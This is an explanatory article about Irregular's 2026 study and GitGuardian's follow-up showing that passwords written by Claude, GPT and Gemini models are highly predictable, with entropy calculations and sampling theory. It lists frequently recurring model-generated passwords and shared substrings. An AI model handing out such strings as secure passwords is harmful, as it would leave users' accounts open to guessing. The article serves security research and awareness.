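# Why passwords written by language models are easy to guess: Irregular's 2026 study and its explanation

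## Random passwords, entropy and how a chatbot picks its next token

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, will write a password on request. The result usually looks strong because it mixes upper-case and lower-case letters, digits and symbols. *Vibe Password Generation*, a February 2026 study by the security firm Irregular, examines how hard such passwords are to guess. Irregular asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and got the same 16-character string, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, 18 times.

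Strength calculators, including the one in the password manager KeePass, rate a Claude password of this kind at about 100 bits, which would make it as hard to guess as the outcome of 100 coin tosses. Among fifty passwords of that strength, the chance of even one matching pair is about 1 in $10^{27}$. Claude's passwords can repeat despite this rating because strength depends on the process that produced the password, which nobody can determine from the characters alone. A chatbot's process differs a good deal from a password generator's.

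### What a password generator does

A conventional generator picks the character for each position at random from a set of allowed characters, each equally likely. KeePass' *Generation Based on Character Sets* gives the example of a user who enters AAAAB as extra characters. This produces the same set as entering AB, so A comes up no more often than B. The recipe in Python's *secrets*, the documentation of a module for handling passwords and similar data, also makes one random choice per character, then joins the results.

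The random choices come from a CSPRNG (cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator), software whose output nobody can feasibly predict. "Pseudorandom" means that an algorithm turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long stream of numbers. KeePass builds its seed from the operating system's random source, the clock, the cursor position and other inputs, and feeds it to a generator built on standard cryptographic functions. Ordinary pseudorandom generators also produce random-looking numbers, but Python's developers warn programmers not to use its default one for secrets, because it is meant for modelling and simulation.

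To calculate the strength of a random password, Irregular takes a set of 70 characters, made up of 26 upper-case letters, 26 lower-case letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols. If each character is equally likely, one pick contributes $\log_2 70 \approx 6.13$ bits of entropy. If the picks are also independent, so that knowing the first 15 characters doesn't help in guessing the 16th, the bits add up, and a 16-character password has about 98 bits. There are $70^{16}$, or roughly $3 \times 10^{29}$, such passwords, all equally likely.

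Both conditions matter, though a small violation reduces entropy only slightly. KeePass has an option that lets each character occur at most once, and lists it among the settings that reduce security. For 16 characters drawn from a set of 70, this rule lowers the entropy from 98 bits to about 95.4, because each pick leaves one fewer candidate for the next.

Other departures are far more damaging. Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker (2005) describe one in *Randomness Requirements for Security*, a best-practice document for internet engineers. A system uses 128-bit keys but derives them from an 8-bit seed, so it can produce only 256 different keys. An attacker who knows the algorithm can run it with every possible seed, so the keys hold only 8 bits of information, however long they are. Statistical tests might not reveal the problem. Eastlake and colleagues point out that encrypting 1, 2, 3 and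 so on with a fixed key produces output that has excellent statistical properties, even though anyone with the key can predict it. Successive rolls of a die, written out as text, would do badly on the same tests but still be hard to predict.

### Shannon entropy and min-entropy

The usual measure of unpredictability is Shannon entropy. For a random choice whose outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, it is

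$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin has two outcomes, each with probability 0.5, so the formula gives exactly 1 bit. A loaded coin that lands heads 90% of the time also has two outcomes, but the formula gives only 0.47 bits because the result is easier to predict.

Shannon entropy is an average over all outcomes, and an attacker may care more about the first guess than about the average. Min-entropy measures how good that guess is. It takes the probability of the single likeliest outcome and ignores the rest:

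$$H_{\min} = -\log_2 \left(\max_i p_i\right).$$

For the fair coin this is again 1 bit. For the loaded coin it is 0.15 bits, since someone who always guesses heads is right nine times in ten. The two measures agree whenever all outcomes are equally likely, so a uniform pick from 70 characters has 6.13 bits by either measure.

When outcomes are not equally likely, Shannon entropy can be much higher than min-entropy. Eastlake and colleagues give the example of a key generator that returns zero half the time and a random 128-bit value the other half. Its Shannon entropy is about 64 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who tries zero will be right half the time. This is why the US standards institute NIST measures random bit generators by min-entropy. Claude's passwords follow a somewhat similar pattern, in which one string comes up far too often and the others vary.

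### From logits to a token

A language model writes text in units called tokens. In ordinary prose a token may be a word or part of a word, but in a random-looking password it is usually a single character. Irregular confirmed this for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by running a password through the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. So the model produces such a password one character at a time, much as a password generator does.

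In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a single step of text generation with toy numbers. The model takes in the user's request and whatever it has already written, then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Their example has only four tokens, with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, while a real vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands.

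The logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)} .$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that divides all the logits before the conversion. At $T = 1$ the four toy tokens get probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution (at $T = 0.5$ the leading token's probability is 0.869) and a higher one flattens it (at $T = 2$ it is 0.453), but the order of the tokens never changes. Two tokens whose logits differ by $d$ have odds of $\exp(d/T)$ to 1, so at a given temperature the odds depend only on the gap between the logits.

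Temperature acts on each step separately. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how language models choose numbers, points out that finding a string's probability at a new temperature therefore requires recomputing the probabilities at every position and multiplying them, rather than rescaling the probability of the finished string.

Many systems then discard the unlikely tokens before drawing, a step called truncation. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. In the toy example, top-k with k = 2 keeps two tokens, at 0.76 and 0.24, while top-p with p = 0.95 keeps three. A typical sampler applies temperature, top-k and top-p in that order. For the open model Qwen3 when it reasons before answering, *DoubtLess*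 (2026) gives the recommended settings as a temperature of 0.6, k = 20 and p = 0.95. Truncation keeps nonsense out of prose, but it makes passwords less random, because cutting off the tail of a distribution can only lower its entropy.

Then comes the draw. The software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that each token owns a segment as long as its probability. It generates a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose segment contains that number. The selected token joins the text, the model computes a fresh set of logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats. (There is also greedy decoding, which skips the random number and always takes the likeliest token. Interfaces that accept a temperature of 0 generally do this or something close to it.)

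Under controlled conditions, the same model given the same text always computes the same logits before the random draw. Those logits depend on the model's training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant, and instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches it to follow requests. Both stages of training shape the probabilities, but neither affects the random number used in the draw.

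### One draw, worked through

A chatbot's passwords can be easy to guess even though it draws every character at random, and even if its operator uses a CSPRNG for the draws. The real example below shows why.

GPT-5.2's API can report the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. Irregular asked the model for a password and checked these probabilities for the first character. Lower-case "v" had a probability of 0.463. Upper-case "V" and lower-case "m" tied for second, followed by two other characters. Everything outside these five had a combined probability of 0.187.

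Put "v" at the start of the line, and its segment runs from 0 to 0.463. If the random number is 0.03, the password starts with "v". If it is 0.2, or 0.4581, the password still starts with "v". These are different random numbers, perhaps excellent ones from a source that no attacker could ever predict, and the differences between them vanish as soon as the software looks up the segment. The attacker has no need to predict the number. Guessing "v" is right 46.3% of the time regardless. (In this particular run the number landed elsewhere and the password began with "V", so the draw really was random.)

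Irregular calculates the entropy of this step from the probabilities as 2.19 bits. This estimate is somewhat low because it treats all the unlisted characters as one. Spreading the remaining probability of 0.187 evenly over the other 65 characters of the 70-character set would raise it to about 3.3 bits, still little more than half of the 6.13 bits of a uniform pick. The min-entropy is 1.11 bits and needs no such correction.

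So a step can add no more randomness than the entropy of its distribution, however good the random number generator is. If the random number has 64 unpredictable bits, about 2 of them reach the password by Irregular's estimate, and the lookup discards the other 62. Using more random numbers does not help either. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes a common alternative to the segment lookup, in which the software adds separate random noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This can use tens of thousands of random numbers for a single character, but each token has exactly the same probability as before. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at the line, where the model sets the lengths of the pieces and the dart contains no information about language.

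The same sampler would make good passwords if the model's distribution were uniform. Each draw would then carry the full 6.13 bits of entropy, and each of the 70 characters would have a probability of 0.014. In GPT-5.2's distribution, "v" has about 32 times that probability.

In experiments on simpler random choices, the fault also lay in the model's probabilities. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. No random number generator can fix this, because even a perfect draw would follow the wrong probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and over 200 calls it answered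 A almost every time. On some of their tasks the top two logits were more than 14 apart, which at a temperature of 1 means odds of over a million to one, so the draw almost always gives the same result.

A password is a chain of such draws, and each one depends on those before it. A password generator's second pick is worth 6.13 bits whatever the first one was. In a language model the first character becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next logits, so a "v" may make one particular second character very likely. The entropy of the whole password is then the sum of the entropies of the steps, each taken given the characters already drawn and averaged over the ways the earlier draws could have gone:

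$$H(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} H(X_t \mid X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}) .$$

The probability of a particular password is likewise the product of the probabilities of its characters, which shrinks quickly as the password gets longer. In Aboulalaâ's example, the most likely word has a probability of 0.45 at every step, so the chance of drawing it seven times in a row is $0.45^7$, or about 1 in 270. This is why a chatbot seldom writes the same long paragraph twice, even though it always favors some words. Claude gave the same 16-character password in 36% of its answers, which requires an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 0.94 per character. A uniform generator gives each character a probability of 0.014.

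## Collecting a model's passwords: what Irregular did and found

Outsiders can rarely see a model's full probabilities, and Claude's API reports none. They can instead ask the model for a password many times and count the answers. Irregular did this with three models and published all 150 passwords, so anyone can check the counts.

### The procedure

Irregular sent each model the same request, "Please generate a password," 50 times, starting a new conversation each time so that no answer could influence the next. The request didn't specify a length or mention symbols, so the model chose both. Some press reports wrongly describe a different test. TechSpot wrote that the models produced 6-character passwords, and TechRadar wrote in *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password* that Irregular asked for 16 characters with symbols, numbers and mixed case.

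The coding agent that wrote the test scripts set the temperature to 0.7, and Irregular's researchers didn't notice at first. This is a common setting, but it probably produced somewhat more repeats than a temperature of 1 would have.

Irregular used Claude through AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In the Claude app, each conversation begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from Anthropic. Bedrock adds no such prompt, so Irregular warns that the app may behave a little differently.

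GPT-5.2 often offered three to five passwords in one reply. It wrote 135 over 50 replies, and Irregular kept only the first from each. Later passwords in a reply are not independent of the first, so leaving them out keeps the three samples comparable, although a real user might well pick the third suggestion.

### What the three models produced

Counting the strings in Irregular's lists gives the following:

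| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different strings out of 50 | 30 | 49 | 50 |
| Copies of the most common string | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Most common first character | G (26) | v (44) | k (21), K (20) |
| Length in characters | 14–16 | 16–24 | 14–18 |
| Passwords that use a character twice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Claude's sample is the most repetitive. One string came up 18 times, and three others came up twice each. (That makes 20 duplicates, 17 of them copies of the most common string, not 18 as TechSpot reports.) The 26 passwords that start with G, 52% of the sample, all begin `G7$kL9#m`. In 46 of the 50 passwords, the second character is 7. Every password contains L, 9, m, 2, $ and #, while 30 of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters never appear.

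GPT-5.2 gave only one exact duplicate, but its passwords closely resemble each other. Of the 44 that start with "v", 25 continue with "Q", and 21 begin `vQ7!mZ`. The 88% share for "v" is well above the 46% probability that Irregular read from the API in a single reply. The temperature of 0.7 may explain part of the gap, and the words the model writes before the password can also shift the probabilities.

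All 50 strings from Gemini 3 Flash are different, but two of them, `kP9#vR2!mZ6*qT4$` and `kP9#vR2!mZ6*qT4`, differ only by the final dollar sign. Irregular writes that almost half of Gemini's passwords start with K or k, but 41 of the 50 in its list (82%) do.

The order of the character types is regular too. Claude's most common password splits into four blocks, `G7$k`, `L9#m`, `Q2&x` and `P4!w`, each made of an upper-case letter, a digit, a symbol and a lower-case letter, in that order. GPT-5.2's `vQ7!mZ2#tL9@pR4$` also has four blocks, but with the lower-case letter first. A generator picking uniformly from the 70-character set would produce Claude's sequence of types about once in 39 billion passwords. Only one of the 150 passwords contains a vowel (a "u", from Gemini), whereas about 46 of every 50 random 16-character passwords would.

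In 2025 the security company Kaspersky reported on 1,000 passwords from ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek. It found that 26% of ChatGPT's, 32% of Llama's and 29% of DeepSeek's lacked a symbol or digits. By contrast, every password in Irregular's lists, which came from newer models, has upper case, lower case, digits and symbols, so a strength meter that checks for these will approve it.

Irregular also tried Gemini 3 Pro, which warned against using the password it had just written because the password had passed through servers. That is a real concern, and GitGuardian, a security firm that looks for leaked passwords and keys in public code, also warns that the provider will know the password and that a log file on the user's computer may keep a copy. But Gemini's warning omits the larger problem that a stranger could guess the password without access to the servers or the log.

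Passwords were also predictable when Irregular asked for a picture instead of text. When it told Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, to choose a random password and write it on a post-it note, the pictures usually showed Gemini's familiar patterns. A slightly different prompt, for a note stuck to a monitor with a secure password on it, mostly produced a well-known joke password from the web comic xkcd instead.

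### The missing repeats

Irregular points out that none of Claude's passwords contains the same character twice, and says that this would be very unlikely if they were random. For a single password it would not be. The second character of a random 16-character password differs from the first with probability 69/70, the third differs from both with probability 68/70, and so on:

$$\frac{69}{70}\cdot\frac{68}{70}\cdots\frac{55}{70} \approx 0.16 .$$

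About one random 16-character password in six has no repeated characters, so a lack of repeats is not enough reason to reject a single password. It is strong evidence only when it holds for a whole sample. The probability that fifty random 16-character passwords would all lack repeats is $0.156^{50}$, or about 1 in $10^{40}$. This figure overstates the improbability, since some of Claude's passwords are shorter and many are copies of one string. Even if one counts each of the 30 different strings once and treats them all as only 14 characters long, the odds are about 1 in $10^{18}$.

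The other two models' passwords also rarely repeat a character. GPT-5.2's passwords are longer, which makes repeats more likely (a random 20-character password avoids them only 5% of the time), yet none of the 50 contains a repeat. Only one of Gemini's does, `k9#vL2!mP9R&zQ5*`, which has two 9s. A random generator making 16-character passwords would have produced about 42 with repeats.

A reader named Clive Robinson disputes that a lack of repeated characters suggests a password isn't random, in the comments on *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. He argues that a well-shuffled pack of cards is random and never repeats a card, and that a program could make passwords the same way, by shuffling the character set and dealing out the first 16. Another reader, Matthias Urlichs, replies that password generators choose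 each character separately, so duplicates are bound to turn up.

Urlichs is right about how generators normally work, and the calculation above assumes the same. But Robinson's point limits what we can conclude from the absence of repeats. Drawing characters from a shuffled set has the same effect as KeePass's no-repeat option, which removes less than 3 bits of strength. The absence of repeats therefore shows that Claude doesn't choose its characters independently and uniformly, but it accounts for very little of the lost strength. Irregular estimates the strength of Claude's passwords at 27 bits and that of one of GPT-5.2's at 20. The rest of the loss, which is far larger, has to come from the shared openings and the repeated strings.

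### GitGuardian's 8,000 passwords

GitGuardian repeated Irregular's test on a larger scale after the study appeared, collecting 200 passwords from each of 40 models by 11 providers. Claude Opus 4.6 again did worst, with only 35% unique passwords, or about 70 different strings in 200. The open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models produced between 50% and 60% unique passwords, and the GPT-5 family never repeated one.

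A model's passwords can all be unique and still be similar. In GitGuardian's sample, 65% of the passwords from Mistral Medium 3.1 contain the substring `x7#pL9`, and 96% of those from Llama 3.3 70B contain `Gx#8dL`. A given six-character substring would appear in about one in 10 billion random 16-character passwords. Nearly all the models also followed some version of the order seen in Claude's passwords: upper case, digit, symbol, lower case.

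Some substrings recur across providers. GitGuardian found `L2` in passwords from 10 of the 11 providers, at an average rate of 27%, where chance would give about 0.3%. The longer `#kL9` appears in passwords from four providers (Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI), at an average rate of 13%. In Irregular's Claude list, 28 of the 50 passwords contain the shorter `kL9`.

Many of the models' passwords still differ enough to tell the models apart. GitGuardian trained Markov chains, simple statistical models that predict each character from the one before, on the passwords of each model and provider. On a fresh set of passwords, the chains identified the right model 55% of the time and the right provider 65%. Many of the mistakes were between similar models.

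GitGuardian confirms Irregular's general finding but not all of its details. GitGuardian's Claude Opus passwords all start with a lower-case letter, while 30 of Irregular's 50 start with a capital, usually G. That gap is too large to be chance. The GPT-5.2 passwords also differ. The string `vQ7!mZ` appears in 6% of GitGuardian's passwords and 42% of Irregular's, and the pair `7!` appears in 52% of GitGuardian's and 90% of Irregular's. Something in the setup must have differed, but GitGuardian's article doesn't give its prompt or temperature, so we can't tell what.

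The two Claude samples may come from the same set of patterns in different proportions. GitGuardian fitted a password-cracking tool to its Opus 4.6 sample, and the tool's first guesses begin `k7$Lm9#`. A minority of the passwords in Irregular's list contain `k7#Lm9$`, the same seven characters with the two symbols swapped.

Irregular's samples also differ from each other. The radio station Gaydio's *Have you ever asked an AI for a password?*, a reprint of a Sky News story, describes another batch of 50 Claude passwords from the firm. The batch had 23 different strings, and the most common, `K9#mPx$vL2nQ8wR`, appeared 10 times. When Sky News tried Claude, the first password it got was `K9#mPx@4vLp2Qn8R`. The story doesn't say which Claude model this was, but the opening `K9#mPx` resembles `K7#mP9`, which Irregular lists as a common prefix for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so it may have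 been a model older than Opus 4.6. This batch has fewer different strings than the published Opus 4.6 list (23 against 30), but its most common string makes up a smaller share (20% against 36%), so an attacker with a single guess would do better against the Opus 4.6 list despite its greater variety.

A blacklist of models' known common passwords is therefore of limited use for judging a suspicious password. `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` is the right first guess for one model at one temperature without a system prompt, but perhaps not for the same model in another setup. The underlying patterns, such as the fixed order of character types and the lack of repeated characters, carry over better to other setups.

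### Separate requests or one batch

Asking for 50 passwords in one message would take fewer requests, but it would measure something different, because the model can avoid passwords it has already written in that reply.

Experiments with simpler random choices suggest that the difference is large. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, for random numbers from 15 standard distributions. They collected 1,000 numbers in one reply and another 1,000 through separate requests, then tested statistically whether each set could plausibly have come from the right distribution. With one reply, the median model passed the test on 7% of the distributions and the best model on 40%. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models did not pass on any distribution.

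Jang and colleagues found a wider gap on easier tasks, which had only two to five possible answers. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. GPT-4o's error averaged 0.52 when each answer came from a separate request, and was 0.03 when it listed many answers in one reply. The much better result is probably due to the simpler tasks, since Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as distributions became more complex and replies got longer.

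Neither study used passwords, but a reader's comment on Schneier on Security fits the pattern. Rob Russell reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not repeat a password in several tries, although all of the first batch of 50 began with a capital letter. GitGuardian also found that 100% of Sonnet 4.6's passwords began with a capital. Russell probably got his 50 in one reply, which would have hidden any exact repeats but not the bias in the first character.

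Separate requests are the right choice because users ask for passwords in separate conversations and don't see what others received. Under Irregular's conditions, Claude would have given about a third of them the same password.

### How much 50 passwords can show

A small sample is enough to show that passwords aren't random if it contains repeats, as Claude's list does. Estimating precisely how often a given password occurs takes a larger sample. One password appeared 18 times in 50, which gives an estimate of 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 50%. With the same proportion in a sample of 200, the interval would narrow to about 30% to 43%.

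A sample of 50 passwords can entirely miss some that the model repeats less often. A password that Claude produces 2% of the time has a 36% chance of never appearing in 50 requests, even though it would be among an attacker's best early guesses. With 200 requests, the chance of missing it falls to about 2%.

The share of different strings also depends on the sample size, so Irregular's 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GitGuardian's 35% are not directly comparable. In Irregular's list of 50 passwords, 26 strings occur exactly once. By a standard rule, the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next password would be new is then 26 in 50, and it only declines as more passwords are generated. Another 150 requests would therefore have added at most about 78 new strings, for a total of 108 in 200, or 54%. So some of the drop from 60% to 35% would have happened even with an identical setup.

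GitGuardian found no repeats in its sample of passwords from the GPT-5 family, but this only sets a floor of about 13 bits on their entropy. If a model picked from just 6,600 equally likely passwords, 200 requests would still yield 200 different strings about 5% of the time. The result therefore rules out pools much smaller than that, but it can't be used to tell a 20-bit password from a 98-bit one.

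All of these figures date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. No one seems to have published a test of this kind for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the models current in December 2026, and the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 may not apply to them. The closest recent evidence concerns names. In *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) gave 19 models ten briefs for naming things such as a game, a software service or a fantasy heroine, and counted the answers over 505 runs. Nine of the models agreed on names like Ledgerly, and GitHub gained 803 projects called Ledgerly in 2026, up from 10. So models still converged on favorites in November 2026, at least when asked for a name. But the test doesn't show what the same models would do with a password, because someone naming a project wants a good name, not a random one.

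## Estimating the entropy of the passwords

Irregular estimated that Claude's 16-character passwords have about 27 bits of entropy and that one 20-character password from GPT-5.2 has about 20. It used different methods because Claude's API returns no token probabilities, while GPT-5.2's returns a few. For Claude, Irregular counted how often each character appeared at each position, which overstates the entropy, probably by a factor of two or more. For GPT-5.2, it added up the entropy of each step in generating a single password. This method is sounder, but an estimate from one password is noisy.

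### Counting characters position by position

The 50 Claude passwords start with G 26 times, k 9 times, g 7 times, and x, T, K and j twice each. Dividing these counts by 50 gives estimated probabilities, and Shannon's formula turns them into an entropy:

$$-0.52\log_2 0.52 - 0.18\log_2 0.18 - 0.14\log_2 0.14 - 4\,(0.04\log_2 0.04) \approx 2.08 \text{ bits}.$$

A uniform pick from 70 characters would have 6.13 bits. Irregular repeated the calculation for every position and added the results. It shows the individual values only in a graph, but recomputing them from the published list gives:

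| Positions | Entropy at each position, in bits | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 2.08, 0.48, 1.10, 1.61, 1.34, 0.48, 1.32, 2.02 | 10.4 |
| 9–16 | 1.51, 1.43, 2.10, 2.39, 2.85, 2.39, 2.28, 2.04 | 17.0 |

The total is 27.4 bits, which matches Irregular's figure, against 98 for a random password of this length. The second and sixth positions contribute least, since 46 of the 50 passwords have a 7 in second place and 46 have a 9 in sixth. The thirteenth contributes most, with 13 different characters. (Some of the passwords have only 14 or 15 characters, so the last two values rest on 45 and 33 passwords. Treating the end of a password as one more character would raise the total to 27.9.)

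### Why the sum is too high

Adding up positions is correct only if the characters are independent. In general, the entropy of a whole string is at most the sum of the entropies of its characters:

$$H(X_1, \dots, X_n) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i).$$

The two sides are equal when the characters are independent, and any dependence between characters makes them differ. In Claude's passwords the dependence is very strong. All 26 passwords that start with G continue with `7$kL9#m`, so the next seven characters add no entropy once an attacker knows the G. The position count still adds 8.4 bits for those seven places, because it treats the characters of passwords starting with G, k and g as if they could mix freely.

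For the first half of the password alone, the position count overstates the entropy by nearly 8 bits. The list contains only 13 different eight-character openings, and 26 of the 50 passwords share the same one. Treating each opening as a single outcome gives an entropy of 2.6 bits, while the position count gives 10.4.

Small samples cause an error in the opposite direction. Fifty passwords will miss some of the rarer characters at each position, which makes the distribution look narrower than it is. A standard first-order correction adds $(K-1)/(2N)$ natural units of entropy (1.44 bits each) per position, where $K$ is the number of different characters observed there and $N$ is the sample size. Over all 16 positions this adds about 1.5 bits, far too little to offset the overcount.

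Irregular calculated its 27 bits by treating each position separately. One remedy is to let each character depend on those before it, which Irregular lists among the questions one could ask of the data. If each character depends only on the one just before it, the same 50 passwords give 12.0 bits, or about 13 with the small-sample correction. If each character depends on all the earlier ones, the total falls to 4.02 bits.

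That last number is no longer believable, because most passwords in the list soon reach a sequence of characters that no other password shares. After that, there is only one example of what comes next, so the estimated entropy of every later character is zero. *Estimating the entropy of binary time series* (2008) describes the same trade-off for strings of zeros and ones. Estimates based on short blocks of symbols are too high because they miss links between symbols that are further apart, while estimates based on longer blocks soon need "astronomical amounts of data" and are too low without enough of it.

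### Counting whole strings

The figure of 4.02 bits can also be reached without looking at characters at all. One string makes up 18 of the 50 passwords, three others appear twice each, and 26 appear once:

$$-0.36\log_2 0.36 - 3\,(0.04\log_2 0.04) - 26\,(0.02\log_2 0.02) \approx 4.02 \text{ bits}.$$

The two calculations agree because the observed frequencies satisfy the chain rule, just as true probabilities do. Statisticians call the result the plug-in estimate because it uses observed frequencies in Shannon's formula in place of the unknown probabilities.

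The sample size limits how high the plug-in estimate can go. If all 50 passwords are different, each gets a probability of 1/50, and the formula gives $\log_2 50 \approx 5.64$ bits whether the true entropy is 10 bits or 98. Gemini's 50 different strings give this value, and GPT-5.2's list, which has one repeated pair, gives 5.60 bits. The maximum rises slowly with sample size. For 200 passwords, the size of the samples in GitGuardian's *the bot fingerprint detecting llm passwords*, it is 7.64 bits. The GPT-5 family reached that maximum because it never repeated a password.

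The estimate of 4.02 bits for Claude's passwords is below the ceiling but still too low. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, attributes such underestimates to "missing mass", the total probability of outcomes that the sample doesn't contain. The plug-in estimate treats this probability as zero. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the share of the sample made up of passwords that appear only once, which is 52% for Claude's list.

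*Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) gives an example with 1,000 draws in which an event that happens only about 5% of the time causes most of the underestimate. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) proves that when there are fewer samples than possible outcomes, the worst-case error of the plug-in estimate stays above a fixed level, however large both numbers are. Nobody knows how many passwords Claude can produce, but it is surely more than the 50 sampled.

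Corrections exist. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) surveys several, including the approach used above, which approximates the bias and subtracts it. For whole strings this raises Claude's estimate only from 4.0 to 4.4 bits. A method by Chao and Shen deals with the missing mass more directly. It first shrinks every observed frequency so that 52% of the probability is left for unseen strings. It then divides each string's term by the chance that a string this rare would appear in the sample at all:

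$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\tilde p_i \log_2 \tilde p_i}{1-(1-\tilde p_i)^{50}}, \qquad \tilde p_i = 0.48 \times \frac{\text{count}_i}{50}.$$

The formula assigns a probability of 0.0096 to a string that appeared once. A string with that probability has a 38% chance of appearing at least once in 50 requests, so the formula counts it about 2.6 times to account for similar strings that didn't appear. The resulting entropy estimate for Claude is 5.3 bits.

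In McCabe and Huang's simulations, the estimators with the lowest bias in undersampled cases, such as Chao and Shen's, tended to vary the most from sample to sample. Chao and Shen's formula gives 10.3 bits for GPT-5.2's list, but that figure depends entirely on one matching pair. The formula is undefined for Gemini's list, where the estimated missing mass is 100% and it reduces to zero divided by zero. McCabe and Huang propose an alternative that had lower error in their tests, but they note that no estimator is unbiased for every distribution.

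A more basic difficulty in Claude's case is that no formula applied to the string counts alone can determine the entropy. Suppose the four repeated strings have exactly their observed frequencies, and the remaining 52% of the probability is spread evenly over other strings. The entropy is 6.8 bits if there are 1,000 of these other strings and 11.9 bits if there are a million. Fifty requests would probably look the same in both cases, with 26 strings that each appear once (even with the smaller pool, the chance of no repeats among the 26 is about 72%).

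The structure of the passwords does limit the range from above, because conditioning on the previous character can only overstate the entropy, apart from sampling error. Here are the estimates from the same 50 passwords side by side:

| Calculation | Bits | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Each position separately | 27.4 | Too high: ignores links between characters |
| Each character given the one before | 12.0 | Too high: ignores longer links; partly offset by the small sample |
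| Whole strings, Chao–Shen correction | 5.3 | Unstable; assumes unseen strings resemble the rare ones |
| Whole strings, plug-in | 4.0 | Too low: ignores unseen strings |

This list doesn't support an estimate much more precise than roughly 5 to 13 bits, and that range applies only to this prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Irregular's figure of 27 bits is best read as an upper limit. Claude's passwords are therefore probably much weaker than that figure suggests, which strengthens the study's conclusion.

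The min-entropy is easier to estimate, because it depends only on the most common string. That string's 36% share gives 1.5 bits, and the 95% confidence interval for the share, 24% to 50%, gives a range of 1.0 to 2.1 bits.

### Adding up the model's own probabilities

GPT-5.2's API reports the five highest probabilities at each step as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs. For example, the probability of 0.463 for "v" as the first character comes from a logprob of −0.77. Irregular calculated an entropy of 2.19 bits for this step by treating everything outside the top five as one outcome.

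Irregular then estimated the entropy of the other characters of the password, `V7m#Qp4!zL9@tR2^xN6$`, in the same way. The first character had the highest entropy of the 20, and most of the others had less than 1 bit each. The total was about 20 bits, compared with about 123 bits for 20 characters picked uniformly at random from a set of 70.

The result is uncertain because it is based on only one password. Irregular instead cautions that it is only an estimate because each character depends on the previous ones. That dependence makes the position count unreliable, but the model's probabilities at each step already account for it.

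A small example shows why. Suppose a generator writes two characters. The first is A or B with equal probability. After an A the second is always 7, and after a B it is one of 16 symbols (none of them a 7), all equally likely. By the chain rule the true entropy is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 4 = 3 \text{ bits}.$$

Adding up the step entropies along one output gives 1 + 0 = 1 bit if it starts with A and 1 + 4 = 5 bits if it starts with B. The generator's entropy is 3 bits, the average of these sums over many outputs. The position count gives 4 bits, and more data would not correct it, because it treats the second character as equally uncertain after an A and after a B.

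In *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove the general result for models that write one token at a time. If the model samples a sequence from its own distribution, the sum of the token entropies along that sequence is an unbiased estimate of the entropy of the whole output, as long as the output's entropy is finite. They wanted to adapt speech recognition systems, but the theorem applies to any such model.

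They also consider a simpler estimate, the negative logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, which uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model drew. It is unbiased too, by the definition of entropy, but usually fluctuates more. For GPT-5.2's first character, it would contribute 1.11 bits if the model drew "v" and more if it drew anything else, while the first estimate would always contribute the step's entropy, 2.19 bits. Both estimates still vary from one reply to the next, partly because GPT-5.2's passwords range from 16 to 24 characters and a longer one has more steps to add up.

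### What the 20 bits leaves out

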